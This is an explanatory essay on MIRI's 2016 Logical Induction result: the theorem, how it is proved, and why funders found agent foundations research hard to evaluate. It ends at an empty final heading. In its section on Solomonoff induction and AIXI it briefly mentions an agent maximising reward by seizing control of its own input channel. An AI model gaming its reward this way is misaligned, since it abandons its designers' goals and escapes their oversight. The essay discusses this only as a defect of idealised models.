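# Logical induction as evidence for funding agent foundations research

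## Agent foundations research and why funders found it hard to judge

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it in September 2016. Their paper, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), presents an algorithm and a long series of proofs about how the algorithm's probabilities behave as it runs. The paper calls its own account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

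MIRI aims to reduce the risk that AI systems more capable than people will do catastrophic harm, and it is funded by donations and grants. Its supporters came to see the 2016 paper "Logical Induction" as the best evidence that abstract research on reasoning deserved funding, and a favourable review of the paper helped MIRI win a $3.75 million grant in 2017. It is harder to tell how strongly the paper supports the case for funding, partly because outsiders had little evidence for judging the research programme behind it.

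### MIRI up to 2016

According to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years its staff mostly explained the problem to others by writing for the public, seeking out influential thinkers and co-hosting an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

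MIRI turned to mathematics in 2013, the year it took its present name. In its strategy for that year, MIRI (2013) reported that Singularity University had acquired the Summit, that a separate organisation had taken over its rationality training courses, and that it would now do less outreach and concentrate on mathematical research. By 2016 it was spending between $1.75 million and $2 million a year. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (then the Open Philanthropy Project, now Coefficient Giving) put MIRI's 2015 expenses at $1.65 million and its income at slightly less. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, told the grantmaker that $3 million to $4 million a year, with two years of reserves, would free him from further fundraising and pay for nine core researchers plus some supporting ones. One large grant could therefore change the scale of the whole programme.

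### What agent foundations research asks

Agent foundations is MIRI's programme of mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason and decide, where an agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Its core is also called "highly reliable agent design". *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review from outside MIRI, describes the field as an attempt to formalise still-fuzzy concepts such as intelligence, agency and optimisation. According to an update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI adopted the name "agent foundations" in July 2016 to distinguish the programme from a newer agenda that it planned to pursue alongside it.

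*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) divides highly reliable agent design into four topics: how an agent should model a world it is part of, what makes one decision better than another, how an agent should reason when it cannot work out all the consequences of what it knows, and how it can reason about a successor more intelligent than itself.

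Soares and Fallenstein argue that building systems and testing them is not enough, and they cite an experiment that Bird and Layzell reported in 2002. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search program that breeds and selects candidate designs, to try to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. A search process can exploit features of the world that its designers left out of their tests, and Soares and Fallenstein expect a system smarter than its designers to do so in ways that make the radio look trivial. They conclude that designers need a precise statement of the problem that the system should solve, and a precise reason to expect this system to solve it. Work on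 the problem statement can start before there is a real system to study, although the reason has to wait until then.

Soares and Fallenstein use computer chess as their model for such work. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to lay out every possible continuation as a branching tree and work backwards from the ends. No computer can hold the full tree, but an engineer who wants to know whether a shortcut plays good chess needs the idea of the tree to say what the shortcut approximates. Soares and Fallenstein want a foundation of this kind for general intelligence.

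Proponents of agent foundations research concede that in many fields application came before theory. They claim only that where mistakes can cost lives, certain theoretical insights must come first. The case for the research depends heavily on that claim, which is a judgement about how engineering works, so no theorem about ideal reasoning could establish it.

From 2018, MIRI described the research it was pursuing as deconfusion, which means making a confusing subject clear enough to think about without contradiction. *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) gives infinity as an example. Eight plus infinity seems to equal infinity, so subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that eight equals zero. The best mathematicians of 1700 had no good answer to this. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor's work resolved the problem by treating two collections as the same size if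 their members pair off exactly. By that definition, adding eight items to an endless list does not change its size, and subtracting one infinite quantity from another has no single answer. A student today can learn this in an afternoon and stop making the mistake, which counts as progress even though Cantor did not have to build anything.

### Logical uncertainty

The confusion behind logical induction concerns probability in mathematics. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that most people would give each of the ten possible values of the 10^100th digit of pi a probability of about one in ten. This is sensible but rather odd, because the digit is fixed, not random, and nobody has proved that the ten digits turn up equally often in pi. Mathematicians make similar estimates all the time. Before any divisibility tests, they usually estimate the probability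 that a large number N is prime as 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, which is about one in 230 for a number near 10^100.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements whose truth follows from what one already accepts but would take too much work to derive. One may not know a distant digit of pi, for example, though enough thought would settle it without any new observation. Uncertainty about an unseen coin toss is different, because thinking alone will not reveal how the coin landed.

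Standard probability theory doesn't allow a probability of one in ten for the statement that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7, although any sensible person would give that answer. By its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from ordinary arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Since "1 + 1 = 2" has probability 1, the statement about the digit must also have probability 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument gives the statement's negation probability 1, so the statement has probability 0. The problem comes from assuming logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

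Garrabrant and colleagues recount that the statistician I. J. Good recognised the difficulty in 1950. One repair, which Ian Hacking explored in 1967, is to enforce the law only after someone has proved that A implies B. The reasoner may then say one in ten, but it may also say nine in ten, because the repair doesn't address the original question of what the probability should be before the proof arrives.

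Soares and Fallenstein see the problem in much more than pi. They imagine a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated contraption that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. A reasoner with the complete blueprint might still be unable to tell which chute the ball will come out of, because the machine is too complex to trace. An AI system is in the same position when it predicts the effects of a plan or of running a piece of software, but game theory and standard probability theory both assume that a reasoner can work out the consequences of what it knows.

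### Dutch books and uncomputable ideals

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a reasoner would accept even though together they guarantee a loss. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and also 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. A bookmaker who sells both takes $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. Frank Ramsey, in an essay published posthumously in 1931, and Bruno de Finetti, in a 1937 paper, used such arguments to defend the laws of probability, because a reasoner who breaks those laws is open to a sure loss.

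The argument demands too much when applied to mathematics. A bookmaker who has worked out that some digit of pi is a 7 can buy a ticket for 10 cents that is certain to pay $1. The reasoner who sold it at that price wasn't foolish, but only lacked a fact that the bookmaker had. Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that only a logically omniscient reasoner could be safe from every such bet, and he and Hacking both called for a weaker requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues set out to supply one by limiting how much computation the bookmaker may use.

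They also drew on Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 as an ideal way to predict data. It considers every computable hypothesis about where a sequence comes from, gives more weight to simpler ones at the start, and adjusts the weights as data come in. Apart from a bounded amount of error, it predicts at least as well as any computable method, but it is uncomputable, so no computer can run it in full. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff induction to plan and picks the outputs it expects to bring the most reward over time.

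MIRI's researchers admired Solomonoff induction and AIXI but thought both inadequate. Both place the agent outside the world it studies, connected only by an input channel and, for AIXI, an output channel, and both assume unlimited computing power. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent could score well on reward by seizing control of its own input channel. They treat the two ideals as examples of what a formal answer looks like, and they draw research problems from the ideals' defects.

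### What a funder could not check

Agent foundations research had no product that funders could try and no experiment whose failure they could see, whereas a donor who pays for a vaccine can ask for trial results. Its problems also had no agreed standard of success. Garrabrant and colleagues write that it is not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution in logical uncertainty, so researchers list properties that a good reasoner should have and look for conflicts among them.

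Academic disciplines usually fill this gap by judging their own members' work. But MIRI was outside mainstream academia, and its papers did not always belong to an established subfield. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found that no neighbouring discipline had yet embraced or fully evaluated the programme. In decision theory, for example, philosophers mostly compare two established theories, causal and evidential decision theory, while MIRI worked almost entirely on a new one of its own. A specialist could check a lemma in one of MIRI's decision theory papers and still have no view on whether the project made sense.

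Open Philanthropy ran into all of these problems when it reviewed MIRI in 2016, and called the work "especially difficult to evaluate". For one of the papers it sent out, it found only one external reviewer with the right background. Independence was also a problem. Paul Christiano had thought about these topics longer than its other technical advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. But he might have collaborated on some of MIRI's older work, which is one reason Open Philanthropy asked for papers by newer staff. The grantmaker suggested that his optimism might come from deeper understanding. But people who find such research promising may also be the ones who stay with it long enough to become experts, and a funder can't easily tell which explanation is right.

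Before the reviews began, MIRI told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably not be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. The prediction may well have been honest and correct, but if so, lukewarm or unfavourable reviews could hardly count against the programme, since one would expect them either way. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the reviews and went ahead. One of its staff, Daniel Dewey, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety.

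A hard theorem looked like a way to make this research easier to judge. MIRI had made this argument in 2013, when it explained why it preferred mathematics to research on strategy. It said that work on AI strategy rests on assumptions many academics reject, while a mathematician with the right background can quickly grasp a clearly stated problem and may enjoy working on it without caring about AI risk. As evidence, MIRI noted that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had commented on one of its draft results within hours of its appearance online. His comment shows that he paid attention to the result, but not that he approved of it. Still, people who think MIRI's fears are silly can check a published proof, and they could check very little else that MIRI produced.

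### Three questions about the result

A correct proof guarantees that the conclusions follow from the definitions. It doesn't guarantee that the definitions capture good reasoning, or that anyone who builds AI will need them. Logical induction has to be judged on each of these three points separately.

- **Soundness:** is the mathematics correct, and is it new?
- **Clarification:** does it clear up the confusion about logical uncertainty that it was aimed at?
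- **Safety:** does it help anyone to make AI systems safe?

Only people who can read the proofs and know the earlier literature can judge whether the work is sound. Showing that it clarifies the subject requires different evidence, such as whether people who have learned the theory now reason about unproved statements without the old contradictions, and whether other researchers can build on it.

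Safety is the hardest to settle, because supporters of the programme have not agreed on how it is supposed to help. Rice and Manheim distinguish four arguments. The most modest, incidental utility, is that the research improves understanding of some relevant topics, with no claim that it matters more than other work. The deconfusion argument is that nobody can hope to align advanced AI (make it do what its creators want) while still so confused about what agents are. The argument from precise specification is that a sufficiently exact theory would let engineers build at least one safe system from the ground up. The argument from prediction is that such a theory could forecast the behaviour of any advanced system, including one that engineers had trained by methods they did not understand.

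How to judge an impractical algorithm depends heavily on which of these aims it is meant to serve. If the aim is deconfusion, logical induction can succeed even if nobody ever runs it. If the aim is precise specification, it has to lead to a design that someone could build. If the aim is prediction, it would have to apply to systems whose makers had never heard of it.

Open Philanthropy reviewed how relevant the agenda was and how much progress MIRI had made on it. Relevance corresponds to safety, and progress includes both soundness and clarification. Reviewers can easily disagree about progress while agreeing on all the mathematics, if one is thinking of how difficult a proof was and another of the confusion it was meant to remove.

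## What the theorem says and how it is proved

About five months before *Logical Induction* came out, MIRI had solved two halves of the problem of logical uncertainty separately but could not combine them. *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (MIRI, 2016) describes both. First, a good reasoner should respect logical relations between claims. For example, "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" should get probabilities that add up to at most 1, even before anyone has run the program. Second, a good reasoner should learn from frequencies, and give a distant digit of pi a one in ten chance of being a 7 because about a tenth of the digits seen so far are 7s.

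### Two partial solutions

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) dealt with logical relations. It begins with a theory, meaning a fixed set of axioms such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. An assignment of probabilities is coherent if it gives every theorem probability 1 and if the probability that one of two mutually exclusive statements is true equals the sum of their probabilities. No program can compute a coherent assignment, because it would have to recognise every theorem. In 2012 Abram Demski described a program whose estimates approach a coherent assignment in the limit. This guarantee is weak, because the estimates for a statement may be absurd until it is proved.

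Inductive coherence is a stronger requirement. It applies to any sequence of statements that a program can write out in polynomial time, meaning that the time to reach the nth statement grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The main condition is that if the axioms prove, for every n, that exactly one of the three statements in the nth triple is true, then the sum of the nth estimates for those statements must approach 1. Two lesser conditions are that the estimate for a contradiction must approach 0 and that the estimates must converge along any chain in which each statement implies the next.

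Suppose each triple consists of a theorem and two contradictions. Exactly one of the three statements is true, and the contradictions' probabilities go to 0, so the theorems' probabilities go to 1. This holds even if the proofs grow far faster than the statements, so the estimates become accurate long before anyone could check them. The algorithm is a modified version of Demski's. It generates random programs, reads the output of each as a list of claims, and accepts a list unless it contradicts what it has already accepted. A statement's probability is the chance that it ends up among the accepted claims. The procedure never counts how often claims of a given kind turn out true, and the paper concedes that there is no reason to expect it to assign 10 per cent to each possible value of a distant digit of pi.

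*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) deals with frequencies. It considers a learner that sees the results of small computations and must predict the results of larger ones, with a delay between prediction and result that grows without limit. The learner can copy from a pool of forecasters and must find out which of them are good.

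Long delays defeat the usual method of choosing between forecasters, which is to add up each one's errors and trust whoever has the lowest total. Suppose the forecasters must predict one coin toss once, a second toss ten times, a third a hundred times and so on, and learn how each coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. Under squared error, a sensible forecaster who always answers one half loses a quarter of a point per prediction. A gambler who always answers "certainly heads" loses nothing on heads and a full point on tails. The latest coin always accounts for about nine tenths of the predictions so far. So whenever it lands heads, the gambler's average loss falls to a tenth of a point or less, much better than the sensible forecaster's, however badly he has done before. The ranking keeps reversing for ever. Similar reversals could occur with ordinary computations,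 for instance if the same chaotic component turned up many times in a large physics simulation.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor's algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a subset of their predictions, chosen so that the result of each was known before the next was made. In the coin example that leaves at most one prediction per coin, and the gambler soon falls behind. If some forecaster in the pool predicts a subsequence as well as anyone could, EvOp's predictions on that subsequence converge to the same quality. But EvOp discards most of the evidence, so it learns extremely slowly. The paper gives bounds on the time needed and adds that "to call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement". The paper also gives no reason to expect EvOp's probabilities to be logically consistent. For example, its probabilities for a claim that a program outputs 1 and for the denial of that claim might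 not add up to 1.

MIRI reported that the methods for one half did not seem to help with the other, and that the two solutions "appear quite difficult to reconcile". The first algorithm filters claims by consistency without using track records, while the second relies on track records and does not check whether forecasts about related claims fit together. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a post of August 2015, had already listed whether one method could do both as an open problem. According to MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced logical induction, Scott Garrabrant arrived at the idea while trying to get both properties at once.

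His idea was to treat probabilities as prices. If prices violate a logical relation, a trader can profit by buying the underpriced claims and selling the overpriced ones. If prices get a frequency wrong, a trader can profit by betting on many claims of the same kind. Requiring that no reasonably fast trader can keep profiting therefore covers both halves of the problem.

### The criterion

To state the demand exactly, Garrabrant and colleagues need five definitions.

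A *deductive process* supplies the proved facts. It is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ ⋯. In the standard example, Dₙ holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, … Each list gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.75, then on day n anyone may pay or receive 75 cents for a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The prices are the reasoner's probabilities.

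A *trader* is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n has the form

Tₙ = c + ξ₁φ₁ + ξ₂φ₂ + … + ξₖφₖ

Each φ is a sentence, and each ξ is a formula for the number of its shares to buy, with a negative value meaning a sale. The cash that changes hands is c, which equals minus the total cost of the order at that day's prices. The formulas may depend on every price up to and including that day's, provided that they vary continuously with those prices. For example, a simple strategy takes φ and "not not φ", which mean the same thing, and buys whichever is cheaper and sells the other, in proportion to the gap between their prices. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

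A *world* assigns true or false to every sentence. A world is *plausible* on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and treats "and", "or", "not" and similar words in the usual way, so that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true. A plausible world can still be impossible. For example, a world in which the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7 stays plausible until the process rules it out, even if the digit is something else.

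*Exploitation* compares a trader's possible losses with its possible gains. To value its holdings on day n, choose a plausible world, count each share at $1 if its sentence is true there and at nothing otherwise, and add the cash. The trader exploits the market if the set of all these valuations,

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, and W is a world plausible on day n },

has a lower bound but no upper bound. There is then some fixed sum that the trader can never be down by in any world still plausible at the time, while its possible gains grow without limit.

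A market meets the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Such a market is called a logical inductor. The main theorem is that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor.

In the paper's simplest illustration, a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Suppose the proof appears on day t. By then the trader has risked at most 50t cents. From then on, every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader exploits the market, gaining another 50 cents each day without limit.

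A trader can also exploit a market by buying shares that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but can prove neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 in total. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can keep buying and its gains will grow without limit.

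The logical induction criterion is much weaker than the classical ban on Dutch books. A reasoner can meet it even if a bookmaker who has computed a thousand digits of pi can profit by betting against the reasoner on every one of them. The criterion requires only that no fast program can make unlimited gains at limited risk by betting against the reasoner forever.

### A bet on the digits of pi

Garrabrant and colleagues consider a series of claims that certain very distant digits of pi are 7s. They pick the digits with the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that a program can easily write down the nth claim but cannot check it by day n. Suppose the market prices each claim at 5 cents, and a trader buys one share in each of 1,000 claims for $50. If the digits behave as they appear to, about 100 of the claims are true and the trader collects about $100. The trader waits for the deductive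 process to settle all 1,000 claims before buying the next 1,000, and makes about $50 each time.

If the trader bought every day without waiting, its possible losses would be unlimited, because in some plausible world none of the unsettled digits is a 7. EvOp waited for results for a similar reason, to stop a forecaster from piling up bets before their outcomes were known.

At 10 cents, the same 1,000 shares cost $100 and pay about $100, so there is nothing to gain. At 20 cents, a trader can sell the shares for $200 and pay out about $100. A very simple program could profit from any price that stays away from 10 cents, so a logical inductor's prices have to approach 10 cents.

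The theorem concerns sequences of claims that the axioms can each settle. If the same fraction p of the claims is true in the long run, whichever infinite selection of them a trader might bet on, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p. For claims that particular digits of pi are 7s, the price approaches 10 per cent if a tenth of the digits in every such selection are 7s, which the theorem does not assume. If a fast program could pick out digits that were 7s more often than others, traders would use it, and the prices of claims about those digits would rise. The 10 per cent therefore depends on what fast programs can predict. Each individual price still goes to 0 or 1 once the process settles the claim.

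### Why strategies must vary continuously

The prices of a logical inductor depend on what traders are about to do, and what traders do depends on the prices. This circularity could leave the market with no prices at all. For example, let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. (Logicians have a standard technique for building self-referring sentences.) A share of χ is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise, so a trader that exploits this will buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above. The table compares that trader with one that changes its order gradually between 49 and 51 cents.

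| Price of χ | Abrupt trader | Gradual trader |
|---|---|---|
| 49 cents | buys 1 share | buys 1 share |
| 49.5 cents | buys 1 share | buys half a share |
| 50 cents | sells 1 share | does not trade |
| 50.5 cents | sells 1 share | sells half a share |
| 51 cents | sells 1 share | sells 1 share |

The abrupt trader's demand jumps from plus one to minus one without passing through zero, so this trader makes a profit whatever price the market sets. The gradual trader's demand is continuous and goes from above zero to below it, so it must equal zero at some price. Here that price is 50 cents, and the market can safely set it.

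Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as meaning that each trader sees the prices with only finite precision. It otherwise limits traders very little. A rule such as "buy if the price is under 40 cents" becomes "buy the full amount up to 39 cents, gradually less between 39 and 40, and nothing above 40". Most of the paper's proofs start with an abrupt trader that would exploit a faulty market, then replace it with a gradual one that does nearly as well.

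### Building the market

The construction has four steps, and all of them are programs that a computer could in principle run.

The proof begins with a list of all the efficiently computable traders. No general method can tell which programs run in polynomial time, so the proof uses a standard trick and lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, the program may run only for the number of steps given by the polynomial's value at n. If it has not produced a valid strategy by then, it trades nothing that day. This limit makes every trader on the list efficient, and it excludes no efficient trader, because each one is also paired with a polynomial large enough to let it finish every day.

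Next, a subroutine named Budgeter caps each trader's losses at a budget of b dollars. It checks the trader's position in every plausible world. If the trader has already lost b dollars in any of them, Budgeter blocks all its future trades. Otherwise, Budgeter shrinks the day's order just enough that the trader cannot lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. Suppose the budget is $10, the trader is down $7 in its worst world, and today's order could cost it another $6 there. The trader has only $3 left in that world, so Budgeter halves the order. A trader that never comes near its limit is unaffected.

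A second subroutine, TradingFirm, adds all these capped traders into one. Nobody can know in advance how large a budget a successful trader needs, so the firm includes each trader once for every whole-dollar budget. It multiplies the orders of trader number k with budget b by 2^(−k−b), and these weights sum to 1. A program can compute this infinite sum exactly, because on day n only the first n traders take part, and above a certain budget the cap doesn't change a trader's orders.

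The weights ensure that if any efficiently computable trader exploits the market, the firm does too. When a trader exploits the market, some copy of it with a limited budget b does too, and the firm receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains. A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, and after weighting, the copies of all the traders together can lose the firm at most $2, so the firm's total gains are still unlimited. To protect the market from every efficiently computable trader, it is therefore enough to find prices that the firm cannot exploit.

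The last subroutine, MarketMaker, finds them. It looks at the firm's strategy for the day, which is a formula for its orders at any possible prices, and considers a rule for adjusting prices:

new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ that the firm would buy at the old prices,

cut off at 0 and 1 so that it remains a price. On any one day the firm trades in only finitely many sentences. If there are m of them, a price list for those sentences is a point in an m-dimensional cube, and the rule moves each point of the cube to another point of the cube. Because strategies are continuous, so is the rule. Brouwer's fixed point theorem states that any continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is.

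At that fixed point, the rule leaves every price unchanged. If the firm were buying φ, the rule would raise its price unless it were already $1, and if the firm were selling φ, the rule would lower its price unless it were already $0. So the firm buys only at $1, sells only at $0, and does not trade at prices in between. These trades cannot make money, whichever sentences are true. For a single sentence, this is the same argument as the one about the gradual trader's demand curve. Brouwer's theorem extends it to many sentences whose prices affect one another.

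The fixed point may involve irrational numbers, which a program cannot write down in full. MarketMaker therefore searches lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm could gain no more than 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. Such a list exists because rational prices close enough to the fixed point meet this bound. The firm's total gains therefore stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. So the firm does not exploit the market, and no efficiently computable trader does either, which proves the theorem.

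MarketMaker does not use the deductive process, so proofs affect prices only through Budgeter, which uses them to determine which worlds are still plausible and how much money each trader has left. Traders that bet on false claims run out of money and lose influence on later prices, while those that bet well can afford larger orders. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their method as being in the style of Solomonoff induction.

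### What follows from the criterion

The paper lists 17 properties that earlier writers wanted from a reasoner with logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to have only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. They compare this to the Dutch book argument for ordinary probability theory, in which one requirement also yields many good properties.

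Most of the consequences concern infinite sequences of sentences, because the criterion permits any finite loss and so does not constrain a particular price on a particular day. An earlier introduction to this line of work, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Introduction*, took the same approach. It studies whether the probabilities a machine gives to a whole series of digits converge to the right value, rather than what probability the machine gives to one digit.

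#### Convergence to coherent beliefs

For every sentence φ, the prices Pₙ(φ) approach a limit P∞(φ). These limits are coherent, meaning that they define a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms. Every theorem therefore has probability 1 and every refutable sentence has probability 0. If φ provably implies ψ, then P∞(φ) is no greater than P∞(ψ), even when the axioms neither prove nor refute either sentence.

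For every way this could fail, the proof finds a trader who would profit from it. If the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining 20 cents each cycle. If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then gain about 10 cents a day. If φ and ψ excluded each other and the price of "φ or ψ" settled below the sum of their prices, a trader could buy "φ or ψ" and sell both φ and ψ.

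Taken alone, this result is not much of an advance. Demski's 2012 algorithm also becomes coherent in the limit. Even a simple method can end up assigning probability 1 to all theorems and only theorems. It starts every sentence at probability 0 and changes that to 1 when a proof is found, so it adds nothing to the proofs.

#### Provability induction

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, lists first among the consequences that logical inductors outpace the deductive process they learn from. That is, if φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows. If every sentence in the sequence is instead refutable, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 0.

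The number n appears twice in this formula, once for the sentence and once for the day. Imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although there is no general proof that it does. Let the nth claim be that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Running the program proves this claim, but that may take until a far later day f(n). The theorem implies that the claim's price is still close to $1 by day n once n is large enough, however fast f grows. Otherwise a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below, say, 95 cents, wait for the proof, collect $1, and repeat.

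Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated formulas without proof, and G. H. Hardy, who insisted on rigour. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before proving it.

The theorem also applies to whether programs finish running. Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide this for every program. But if a fast procedure generates programs that all finish, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to the nth program finishing approaches 1 as n grows. If the programs never finish and the axioms cannot prove that they don't, the probability it assigns to any given one running forever does not converge to 1. Still, for any computable function f, the probability it assigns to the nth program running for more than f(n) steps approaches 1 as n grows.

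These results apply to individual instances, not to general laws. A logical inductor can become confident that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on each new input, while its probability that the program does so on every input may never reach 1. In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that belief in a general statement should approach certainty as the examples accumulate. Logical inductors lack this property, and no computable method whose beliefs are coherent in the limit can have it.

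#### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the things it calls 80 per cent likely turn out to be true. The paper's theorem applies to any efficiently computable sequence of sentences that the axioms can each settle. It concerns the sentences whose price Pₙ(φₙ) lies between two numbers a and b, with partial weight for those near the edges to preserve continuity. Suppose there are infinitely many. If the running fraction of them that are true converges, its limit is between a and b. If the fraction doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often.

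The second case is necessary for the same reason that simple scoring failed in the coin example. Suppose one distant digit of pi decides whether one sentence is true, another digit decides the next ten, another the next hundred, and so on. If nobody can predict the digits, 50 per cent is the right probability for every sentence. But just after a very large group turns out true, nearly all the sentences so far will have been true, so the forecaster will look badly calibrated even though it made no mistake.

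Calibration is a fairly weak property, because a forecaster can fake it. If too few of its 80 per cent forecasts are coming true, it can raise the average by calling some certainties 80 per cent likely. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove something stronger. Sentences can be selected by any rule that a fast program could apply, including rules that look at the market's own prices. If the fraction of truths among the selected sentences converges, their average price converges to the same number, so no such rule can find a lasting bias. The bias disappears even if the fraction never converges, provided that a fast program can also find out whether the earlier sentences were true before the next forecast is due.

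#### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A formal language that can describe computations can describe a computable market. It therefore contains sentences about the market's own prices, such as "the price of φ on day n lies between a and b". The introspection theorem covers efficiently computable sequences of sentences φₙ, with bounds aₙ and bₙ that a trader could calculate from the prices. For any margin δₙ that shrinks to zero and that a fast program can compute, there is an error εₙ that also shrinks to zero, such that:

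- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ and bₙ by more than δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") is greater than 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside that range by more than δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") is less than εₙ.

A logical inductor comes to have nearly correct and nearly certain beliefs about its own current probabilities, except when a probability is almost exactly on a boundary.

The exception leaves room for paradoxical sentences. For each day n, let χₙ be true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. The theorem on paradox resistance states that this price, Pₙ(χₙ), approaches 0.8 as n grows. The prices get so close to 80 cents that no fast trader can predict which side they will fall on, and the running fraction of these sentences that are true keeps returning to near 80 per cent. The paper gives the example of a friend with a precise brain scanner, who asks how likely it is that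 at ten o'clock tomorrow you will believe this very claim with less than 80 per cent confidence. If you became confident that the claim was true, it would be false, and if you became confident that it was false, it would be true, so your belief would hover near 80 per cent.

Logical inductors also trust their later beliefs. On the supposition that it will later consider φ more than 95 per cent likely, a logical inductor gives φ a probability of roughly at least 95 per cent, even if its current probability for φ is low. Logicians showed in the 1930s that a formal system cannot place strong forms of this trust in its own proofs. A logical inductor avoids this obstacle because it needs only approximate trust, and because it treats a later belief exactly on a paradoxical boundary differently from one merely near it.

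### What the paper concedes

Garrabrant and colleagues write that their algorithm "does not use its resources efficiently". Although the traders are fast, the market that resists them is slow because each day it has to run a growing list of traders, check their holdings in every combination of truth values for the sentences involved, and search blindly through price lists until one works. Each additional sentence doubles the number of combinations. A narrower class of traders, such as those that need at most n² steps, would allow a faster market, but its beliefs would be less sophisticated because fewer traders would correct them.

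It is also unknown, for practical purposes, how long the good behaviour would take to appear. Provability induction guarantees that for every margin of error there is a day after which the prices stay within it, but it puts no limit on how late that day may be. The bounds that do exist are poor by the paper's own account. The paper also proves that changing the prices on finitely many days makes no difference to the criterion, so a logical inductor would still be one if its prices on the first billion days were replaced with nonsense. The theorems therefore cannot guarantee that a given probability on a given day is reasonable.

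A logical inductor also falls short on number 15 of the paper's list of desirable properties, which matters more for anyone who wants to build an agent. This property is that a reasoner should be able to direct its effort at the claims that bear on a decision, and stop when it knows enough to decide. MIRI had introduced the whole problem with an example of an agent choosing between two sorting programs, quicksort and mergesort, for a particular set of data. Running both would show which is faster but would defeat the purpose. A logical inductor would eventually give good probabilities for a series of such questions, but it can't give priority to the one the agent is facing, because it works through its traders and sentences in a fixed order whatever is at stake.

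The paper leaves two other properties on its list undecided. One is the ability to give sensible answers about impossible situations. An agent that follows a fixed program might need this to ask what would happen if its program produced a different output than it actually does. The other is the ability to count old evidence in favour of a newly invented theory, as physicists did when general relativity explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit.

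### What the proof settles

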